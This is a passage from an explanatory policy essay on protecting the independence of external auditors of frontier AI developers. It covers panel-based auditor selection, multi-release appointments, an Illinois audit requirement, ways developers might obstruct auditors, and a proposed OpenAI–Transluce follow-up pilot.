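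Outside selection deals with access more directly. A panel would choose each developer's auditors from a list of qualified organisations. The developer could object to an auditor only for a stated reason, such as a recent security breach, and the panel would decide whether the objection was sound. The developer therefore couldn't exclude an auditor from its next audit just because of a harsh report.

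The appointment should also last for more than one model. An auditor appointed for the next three releases has much less to fear from writing a blunt first report, provided the developer can't end the arrangement early because of the auditor's findings. The pressure to soften reports returns as renewal approaches. A non-renewable term avoids this but loses what the auditor has learned about the developer's systems. As a compromise, the panel could reappoint auditors without asking the developer's opinion of their reports.

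Existing law only partly protects auditors' independence. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in January 2028 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which will also have to publish summaries. But the developer still hires the auditor, so it could legally replace a strict firm with a more lenient one the following year.

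Neither remedy would stop a developer from obstructing an auditor it didn't choose. It could issue access keys late, send junior staff to meetings or declare every useful document confidential. A selection panel would need the auditors' records of requests and refusals, and some power to act on them. Whoever appoints the panel could also favour certain auditors, and few people have both the expertise to choose well and no ties to a developer. Auditors can have such ties too. Miles Brundage, who heads the evaluation institute AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Such experience is useful in an auditor, and excluding everyone who has it would leave very few candidates.

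OpenAI and Transluce could try a small version of outside selection in their planned follow-up, which should last about eight weeks and give Transluce broader access. They could agree now that OpenAI will not cancel the follow-up because of the pilot's findings, and that someone outside OpenAI will rule on disputed redactions. Neither change requires a new law or a levy, and both would give Transluce less reason to worry about what it writes in its first report.
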